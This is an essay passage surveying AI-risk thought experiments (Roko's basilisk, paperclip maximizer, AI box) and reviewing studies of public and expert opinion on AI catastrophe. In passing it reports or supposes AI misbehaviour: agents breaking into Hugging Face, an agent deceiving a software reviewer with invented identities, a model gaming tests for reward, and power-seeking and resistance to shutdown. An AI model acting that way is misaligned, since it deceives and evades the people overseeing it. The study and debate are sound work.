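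Fear spreads a chain letter more directly than it spreads Roko's basilisk. A chain letter tells frightened recipients to send copies, while Roko's AI wanted donations, which a frightened reader could make without telling anyone. Telling a friend would also put the friend in danger, so a considerate believer would keep quiet, as Yudkowsky demanded. A less considerate one might recruit other donors to please the AI, though the frightened readers who wrote to RationalWiki were asking for help with the idea.

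The basilisk must therefore have spread mainly through people who did not believe in it. This is consistent with the 2016 survey, in which far more people had heard of the basilisk than accepted Roko's argument.

A better comparison for Roko's basilisk is The Game, a long-running internet joke. Everyone who knows about The Game is playing it, and players lose whenever they think about it, so mentioning it makes everyone within earshot lose. RationalWiki's article calls the basilisk "a grown up version of The Game", and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists a page about the joke in its references. For people who don't believe in the basilisk, telling a friend "now it will punish you too" is the same sort of prank. This would explain why articles can announce that readers are now in danger and then call the idea silly. Unlike The Game, which is harmless, the basilisk really frightens a few people.

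### Whether the ban made the basilisk famous

The most popular explanation for the basilisk's fame is the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something can draw more attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who drew attention to pictures of her Malibu home by trying to have them removed from the internet. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) describes another case, in which French intelligence allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed. The article became the most viewed page on the site.

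An editor mentioned the affair on RationalWiki within months of Yudkowsky deleting the post in July 2010, but *Slate* did not cover it until four years after the deletion. If people had rushed to find out what he was hiding, interest should have risen sooner. The ban could still have helped the thought experiment spread, even if it made nobody curious in 2010, because it gave Auerbach much of his story for *Slate*.

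The paperclip maximizer got attention without any ban. Programmers on Reddit were already discussing it in October 2010, less than three months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. The AI-box games have involved a well-kept secret since 2002, which made people on forums curious but did not make the games a regular subject for journalists.

Research on censorship also gives only limited support to the Streisand explanation. In September 2014, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts tracked users who got around the block with virtual private networks, which let them connect through a computer abroad. According to Lantern's summary of the study, 53% of previously active users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using Instagram. New Twitter accounts in China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, although the government had blocked Twitter for years.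 Many of the newcomers had shown no previous interest in politics, but began following activists and reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

Hobbs and Roberts distinguish the Streisand effect, in which more people see the censored material, from what they call a "gateway effect." In a gateway effect, fewer people see the material, but those who find a way around the censorship also discover other things they could not reach before.

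LessWrong's ban may have had a mild gateway effect. Users who wanted to discuss the basilisk had to go elsewhere, for example to RationalWiki, where they would also find criticism of the forum's other ideas. This may be one reason the basilisk became so closely tied to LessWrong's reputation. The comparison with internet censorship is loose, since readers needed no special software to leave the forum, and nobody has measured how many went elsewhere to discuss the basilisk.

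Access to information is not enough to create interest in it. In a field experiment in China, Chen and Yang (2018, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) found that people given free access to the uncensored internet did not start looking for politically sensitive information on their own. They did so after temporary encouragement and continued when it ended, but passed on only a little of what they learned. The basilisk's history looks somewhat similar. Anyone could read about it on RationalWiki for years, but most people had no reason to look until a magazine covered it.

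Famous examples also make suppression look less effective than it is, because people rarely hear about the cases where it works. If moderators deleted 1,000 embarrassing posts and ten became famous as a result, deletion would have backfired 1% of the time. But someone who collected well-known examples would find ten failures and no successes.

Hobbs and Roberts cite other work by Roberts that found even small obstacles can greatly reduce what people read, especially when they do not notice the censorship. Yudkowsky made his censorship obvious by scolding Roko in public and leaving a notice in place of the post, so the affair is poor evidence about what would have happened if he had removed the post quietly.

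RationalWiki points out that LessWrong users normally ignored silly posts and might have ignored Roko's, which is the best argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction mattered. But Roko was a respected contributor and his post described a threat to its own readers, so it was not an ordinary silly post even before Yudkowsky reacted.

### What the cases cannot separate

The table compares the five stories by features that might have helped them spread. The entries are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

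| Story | Threat to the listener in person | Ban or secret | Ease of retelling | Vivid image | Celebrity attention | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Yes | Ban | Easy in the popular version | A monster, though only in the name | Musk and Grimes | Little for the popular version, a lot for Roko's |
| Paperclip maximizer | No more than to anyone else | Neither | Easy | Yes | Musk, with strawberries | Very little |
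| AI box | No | Secret transcripts | Easy | A prisoner and a guard | Little | Very little |
| Treacherous turn | No more than to anyone else | Neither | Easy | None of its own | Little | Some |
| Pascal's mugging | No | Neither | The plot is easy, the point is not | A mugger | Little | Probability |

Five stories are too few to test six possible causes, since several explanations will fit them equally well. For example, only the basilisk involves a personal threat, a ban or a famous couple, so if it did spread further than the others, any of these could be responsible.

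Some of the features also caused others. The threat led to the ban, and the name led to the pun that brought the celebrity coverage. Musk and Grimes cannot be the reason that *Slate* wrote about the basilisk in 2014, because the article came first, but they could be responsible for much of the attention since 2018.

The paperclip maximizer reached a large audience although it doesn't threaten its listeners personally and was never banned. It has a simple plot and a vivid image, and it requires almost no prior knowledge. The popular version of the basilisk shares these features. Among the less popular thought experiments, the treacherous turn lacks an image and Pascal's mugging requires some arithmetic. The three features are therefore plausible requirements for wide popularity, but they are probably not enough, because the AI box has them too and is less popular.

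An experiment could at least separate the effect of the personal threat from that of the ban. Researchers could write four versions of the basilisk story. The AI would punish either everyone who has heard of it or only the engineers who delayed it, and a forum would either ban the idea or allow it. The researchers could give each version to a different group and count how many people retell it within a month. The experiment would not measure luck, which may have mattered just as much. Lantz could have chosen another theme for his game, and Musk might never have thought of the pun.

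## Whether stories of AI catastrophe change public opinion

Searches of research databases and the web found no experiment testing whether the paperclip story changes people's opinions about AI. The main experiments on AI risk messages did not use the AI box or Roko's basilisk either. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from studies that showed people headlines, news items, short arguments and campaign messages. These often have the same conclusion as the thought experiments but seldom have a plot.

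The closest thing to a test of a thought experiment is a pilot study by Wilson, who wants more public outreach about AI risk. Participants spent about three minutes on an explainer based on Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell which applicants are honest. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. *Effective AI Outreach*, an account of the same pilot with 100 participants, reports that 79% felt at least some increase in concern. Participants judged for themselves how much their concern had changed, and after reading a warning they could easily guess which answer its author hoped for.

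Stories about AI catastrophe could make people more worried about it, distract them from other harms, or make the subject look ridiculous. Researchers have tested the effect on worry many times, and one team has tested whether the stories distract from other harms in three large experiments. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether they make the subject look ridiculous.

### Raising concern

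In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

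People who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% of the scale's range. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

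Whole news items may change people's views more. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes an April 2023 test by an organization that works to raise awareness of existential risks. The organization showed each of seven media items to 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. To measure awareness, it asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction.

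| Media item | People who became more aware of AI as a risk | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
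| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that items from trusted outlets work better, but the gap between 52% and 48% amounts to two people, and the items differed in content as well as outlet. The study also compared people only with their own earlier answers, so it cannot separate the effect of the item from the effect of being asked about extinction twice.

A less favorable result from AI Impacts, a small research group, shows why such tests need a control. In August 2024 the group published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It also tested the arguments on about 570 Americans and described the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main poll, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated again. Estimates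 rose for 20% of participants, fell for 15% and stayed the same for 65%. The average rose by about 1.3%.

One of the eleven texts was a dummy, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be a response to reading anything presented as an argument.

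In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. A story's effect may depend heavily on whether the teller includes objections, which people who retell the paperclip story as a warning seldom do.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about new agents with bad goals, which the paperclip story illustrates, did less well. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so this order could easily be due to chance.

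People already interested in the subject can also change their minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares spoke and Kestin put counterarguments to him. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% did not change their answers.

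Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience was far from typical, since 93% had agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, the speaker was a co-author, and the researchers acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

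All of these studies measured opinions shortly after people read, watched or heard something. Hoes and Gilardi and the Observatory recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. An answer given minutes after reading may reflect what is on someone's mind at the time rather than what they will believe next year. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the persuasive effect had faded when people answered again months later. But testing people after a single reading may underestimate a famous story's effect, because people can come across it many times over several years.

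### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst of the six themes.

This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages change their opinions, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people more concerned. The researchers explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Those explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

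Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward case for their view, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised concern about nuclear war. They argue that its audience already knew about Hiroshima and that many people remembered bombed cities. If they are right, stories about AI catastrophe should become more persuasive once something similar has happened.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives this idea some support. It describes two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead told the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable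 persuasive effect".

Engagious changed other things at the same time. In the August script, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. The firm does not report how many people took part, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. It also found in July that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

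### The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. A week later, *The Washington Post* described existential risk from AI as hypothetical and "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both articles as examples of critics who want to set the subject aside. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained more mildly that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the danger very easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

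Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. On most measures, participants who read headlines about existential risk did not rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group did. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale.

The main sign of distraction came in the second study, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. People in that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

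This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the first few minutes afterward. The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The rating scales also let participants express concern about every risk at once, whereas editors, research funders and legislators have to choose which risks to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less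 visible. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that a year of growing public alarm had probably not drawn attention away from those harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim about institutions, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and helps companies steer discussion toward the future. For each effect, a critic would have to show that it is happening, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it leads people to neglect present harms. The paper particularly questions the claim about companies, since their recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

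Splitting up the claim this way makes it easier to test but does not refute it. Executives could dominate a policy debate for other reasons, such as their money, and talk of extinction might still help them. Answering the question would require records of budgets, news coverage and legislation over time, and a survey of individuals would not be enough.

### Ridicule

The best evidence on ridicule comes from a survey of people who had read a plain statement rather than a story. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organization Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans for their opinion of the statement. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, analyses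 the explanations of those who disagreed.

The most common explanation, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 2.9%, or about ten people, dismissed the danger as science fiction or blamed films for the fear. That figure may be an undercount, since Rethink Priorities lists a remark about "catastrophic fairy tales" under a different theme, the belief that people will always control AI.

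So ridicule does not seem to be the main obstacle for a sober one-sentence statement signed by famous people. A story about paperclips or the basilisk might get a different reaction. Researchers could test this by having one group read the story and another read the same argument without it, then asking both groups how seriously they take people who worry about AI.

Researchers who study these fears can sound dismissive of them. When Hoes announced the results on social media, she wrote that people consistently prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding, arguing that any bias Hoes had would have pushed her toward the opposite result.

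### The dispute over science-fiction comparisons

Advocates disagree about what to say when someone compares AI risk to the *Terminator* films, and many reject the comparison. The essayist skluug, who wants them to embrace it, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said in 2021 that such films had damaged work on AI risk. She argued that people who picture robots with a deep loathing for humanity will naturally find the concern ridiculous. In 2018, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

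skluug replies that the films do not show this loathing. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back when they try to switch it off. That is instrumental convergence, as in the paperclip story. Anyone who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* presumably wants to know whether machines might wipe out humanity, and not whether they will travel through time. An advocate who answers no and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave the audience confused or suspicious.

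The essay also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits two films about asteroids, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, with helping to win political support for work on the asteroid threat. Ord is not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

skluug is right about the plot, but audiences may remember a film differently. Someone who has forgotten Skynet's motive and remembers a robot with a gun will not think of instrumental convergence when an advocate mentions *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that blockbusters leave people with the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". skluug's strongest point does not depend on the audience's reaction, however. If the comparison is accurate, advocates should not deny it just because it is embarrassing.

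The most relevant experiment concerns autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". According to a summary on the politics site Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction influences opinion about these weapons. They asked some people first about the science fiction they had seen and then about the weapons. A passage quoted by Bleeding Cool reports that people who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if the questions about films came first. The order of the questions had this effect only among the most devoted fans, not in the sample as a whole.

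Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons did not change when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing it neutrally. She concluded that people's fear comes from the weapons rather than the label, although the label did seem to affect media coverage.

These results don't strongly favour either side. Reminding science fiction fans of the genre did not make them dismiss the danger, which is mild evidence against the fear of ridicule. But the people Piper had in mind were probably not fans, and a weapon that chooses its own targets is much easier to take seriously than a superintelligence. The script for the August focus groups mentioned the resemblance to science fiction, and participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but it still worked better than the July script. Admitting the resemblance may do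 little harm when the speaker can also describe a real case.

Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people use *Terminator* analogies because there are so few real comparisons in history. Advocates can now draw some real comparisons from the events of 2026, so whether they embrace or avoid fiction may matter less than it did.

### Why the stories cannot take the credit for rising concern

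The share of Americans who think of AI as a possible cause of extinction appears to have grown quickly. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys that asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In December 2022, 7% of respondents included AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

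The Observatory recruited 300 people through Prolific, so its headline should not have described them as "the US public". With a sample that size, sampling error alone could move the latest figure of 34% by about five points in either direction. The Observatory's author does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself but thinks the increase is real.

More people say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it directly than think of it unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that had stayed fairly steady. But in their own 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

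The Observatory's first survey took place just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later ones followed the release of increasingly capable products. The author suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI, what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, and the heavy media coverage that followed. People also heard more warnings, jokes and stories about AI during these years, so the rise alone cannot show which of these influences mattered.

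The timing gives some reason to doubt that the thought experiments were the main cause. The basilisk and the paperclip story had reached large audiences by the end of 2018, but only 7% of respondents named AI in December 2022. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero even after the extinction statement of 2023. Searches began to rise in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

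The stories could still have helped people make sense of later events. Someone who already knew the idea of an AI escaping from a box might have been quicker to see why the break-in at Hugging Face mattered. To test this, researchers would have needed to find out before the break-in who knew the stories, then compare how those people and others reacted to the news.

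## How AI researchers judge the thought experiments and their arguments

The large surveys of AI researchers cover the arguments behind stories such as the paperclip machine, the AI box and the basilisk, or simply the likelihood of a catastrophe, but not the stories themselves. Researchers' opinions of the stories come from interviews, comments on questionnaires and published objections, nearly all of which concern the paperclip machine.

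### Russell's argument

AI Impacts, the group that tested ten arguments on the American public, has also surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In at least three of these surveys, it asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook.

Russell's argument concerns a machine that optimizes by looking for the settings that give its objective the highest value. The objective usually covers only some of the things the machine can affect. The machine will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of them, the result may be very bad. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) showed researchers the argument's conclusion: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

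Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units a day and cleans all 50 tonnes of its waste, using energy that could make one more unit. A manager who cares even slightly about the river downstream would keep cleaning the waste. A machine told only to maximize output would dump all 50 tonnes to make the extra unit, because its objective does not include the river. The paperclip machine is the extreme case, because its objective includes only paperclips.

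In 2023, 41% of the researchers asked said the argument pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% said the problem was among the most important in the field. Most considered it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. A researcher can think a problem is important and still see no good way to start on it, or expect it to be easier once more advanced systems exist.

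The answers in 2022 followed the same pattern, while researchers in 2016 had rated the problem as less important, less urgent and less difficult. The results are fairly comparable because almost all the questions were identical in the three years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. That survey may well have repeated the question about Russell's argument, but Portfolio's detailed account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives no answers to it.

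Russell's argument is about people choosing an objective that leaves something out. It therefore supports Bostrom's version of the paperclip story and the popular version about a careless request. It does not cover the version Yudkowsky says he intended, in which training leaves the AI with a goal nobody chose. A researcher could accept one argument and reject the other, and the survey results would not show it.

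Researchers seem less convinced that AI will seek power. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked, for each of eleven traits, how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have it. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. This is the survey item closest to instrumental convergence, though someone who accepts that argument might still expect designers to have solved the problem by 2043.

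In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify which concerns or misunderstandings, so someone who accepts Russell's argument could still have answered this way if they were thinking of people who had learned about AI from *The Terminator*.

### How far to trust the percentages

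The survey's most quoted figure is researchers' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of this question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

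AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,052 of them, about one in ten, responded. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how common that worry is. If those who gave at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%.

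A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 survey, thought it implausible that response bias had a threefold effect, because AI Impacts had told researchers the survey was about "progress in AI". Grace and colleagues compared groups of researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. That check is useful but incomplete, because worried researchers in each group could still have been more likely to reply.

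Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience that knew the event's subject in advance. The audience's average estimate before the event was 50.5%, while AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares think self-selection explains part of the gap, along with differences in wording and two years of progress in AI.

Researchers also gave different answers to differently worded questions within their own survey. In 2023, 47% of those asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance gave it at least a 10% chance. Among those asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, 51% did. The second risk is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. The two questions went to different people, so the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into a few percentage points.

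Researchers' answers about timing were even less consistent. In the 2024 survey, they expected a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2098 that machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that researchers don't have settled opinions about timing.

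Researchers can also consider a danger real without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 43% and 46% thought the same about the two scenarios closest to the paperclip story, in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

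The surveys are good evidence that concern about extreme outcomes is common among people who publish AI research, but much weaker evidence of how likely those outcomes are, because publishing AI research does not make people good at forecasting.

### Knowing the argument and accepting it

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and explained the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue what people want) and instrumental convergence to them. Many had not heard of AI alignment before. The most common objections to instrumental convergence were that designers would not train an AI in a way that gave it an incentive to seek power, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

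According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by their colleagues to more philosophical material. A story about paperclips may therefore be a poor introduction to the subject for them, even if it works well for the public.

Severin Field then surveyed 111 people himself, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

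| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence. Roko based the benevolent AI in his story on the last idea in the table, so few of these researchers could have followed the original version.

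People who did not know the term could still accept something like the idea. Of Field's respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. But 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

People who knew the ideas better tended to worry more. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The relationship was weaker for instrumental convergence. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

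Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI read about its dangers and learn the terms. A person's job could also explain both their worry and their knowledge of the terms. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through an AI safety fellowship.

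An invented example shows how much difference ten people can make. Suppose that all ten know instrumental convergence well and none thinks the risks are overstated, while 46% of the other 101 respondents think so, whether or not they know the term. If 13 of these others know it, 6 of the 23 people who know the term (26%) will call the risks overstated, compared with 46% of those who don't know it. The people who know the term will look much less sceptical even though learning it changed nobody's mind.

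The part of the study best suited to showing cause and effect was a reading test in which Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts: an essay by Russell, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's the most plausible, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

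Field's survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Here the bias could affect the correlation as well as the percentages, because researchers who know the arguments well and reject them may have seen little point in answering.

### Whether language models have a single goal

A common objection to the paperclip story is that today's AI systems are nothing like the machine in it. One of Field's respondents wrote that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". These models learn to continue text, and the same model can write a poem in one conversation and correct a tax form in the next, so it is hard to say what it would be maximizing.

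*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) makes a more formal version of the objection. It refers to the "paperclip maximization problem" and argues that writers on alignment have conflated two kinds of catastrophe, which it calls strategic and agnostic, and that only the strategic kind is unsafe. It defines strategic misalignment and offers a proof that most machine learning algorithms used in practice do not have this problem. It also argues that a theory is empty if its limits cannot be specified.

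That complaint is fair, because the paperclip story is not explicit about which machines it applies to, and people have used it to warn about everything from financial software to car makers. But a proof about the algorithms in use in 2020 does not apply to later ones, and it establishes safety only if its definition covers everything that could go wrong.

Another of Field's respondents replied that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about language models. The warnings mainly concern future systems that act on their own over long periods. Companies have already turned language models into agents that pursue assigned tasks, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A system can behave this way without a permanent goal if it pursues a temporary one hard enough while ignoring something people care about, as Russell argues.

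The objection is right that the story's machine, which holds one goal forever, is a poor description of a language model, but it is only partly right about the argument. A system that drops its goal when the task ends has less reason to take over the world than one that never stops. How much less depends on how long the tasks are and what the system may do to complete them.

The researchers Gates interviewed raised a related objection, that designers would not build in the incentive to seek power. According to instrumental convergence, they would not have to, because almost any goal creates that incentive. The researchers also suggested supervision, which is more promising because it does not assume that designers get the goal right. It does assume that supervisors can tell what the AI is doing. In a British government test, an agent invented identities to win over a software reviewer, which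 shows that supervisors cannot always tell.

### Whether a clever machine would understand

Some people expect a superintelligence to realize that nobody wanted so many paperclips. The usual reply is that it could understand what people want without wanting it too. A con man, for example, understands very well what his victims want and uses that understanding to rob them.

This reply is correct but does not fully answer the objection. When Bostrom wrote in 2003, it was natural to imagine programmers having to specify a goal precisely and forgetting something. Language models have since learned a great deal from ordinary text about what people mean. If a system already understands what people want, its developers may only have to make it act on that understanding, without first defining human values. This makes the version about a careless request much less likely.

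The remaining difficulty is that developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can observe. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the programs it writes pass a set of tests. The model may understand that the company wants programs that work, but a program that recognizes the tests and produces the expected answers earns the same reward as a working one. This training does not favour the working program, and a model that understands the tests better will find cheating easier.

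Because understanding what people meant is different from wanting to do it, a system might understand an instruction and still fail to act on what people meant. This does not show that failure is likely, and anyone who uses the paperclip story to argue that it is likely claims too much. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a particular training method produces systems that act on what people meant.

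### Whether stories take the place of evidence

Some critics object more to the use of stories than to their details. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects AI ethics scholars' complaints about people who work on alignment. These complaints include assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, failing to describe how AI would cause one, and "fabricating a story about an AI seeking to eliminate its operator". One of Field's respondents made a similar complaint about the text he had given them: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

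The complaint about the fabricated story presumably refers to Colonel Hamilton's drone, which nobody has traced to researchers working on alignment.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes a difference in method that explains some of this disagreement. Engineers start with problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People who take what he calls the philosophy approach think about very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. Engineers can see these thought experiments as a substitute for work on existing systems.

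The best defence of thought experiments is that some mistakes are too harmful to learn about from experience, so people have to reason about a system before anyone builds it. A thought experiment can reveal a flaw in a plan without any data, as the drone story did with its scoring rules. But it cannot show how often a real system would exploit the flaw, so the critics are right about the probabilities.

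### An economist's model of the paperclip machine

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) models the paperclip story and concludes that the disaster is less likely than people outside economics believe. He begins by setting aside his field's usual models, which assume that everyone gains from taking part in a market, because a superintelligence could take resources instead of trading for them.

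He instead uses the "jungle model" of Piccione and Rubinstein, in which each agent has a certain amount of power and can seize goods from anyone weaker. The model has a stable outcome, which is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. That is limited reassurance, because a world in which the strongest agent owns everything can also be efficient. In the model, people are safe from the paperclip machine only as long as it has no power over them.

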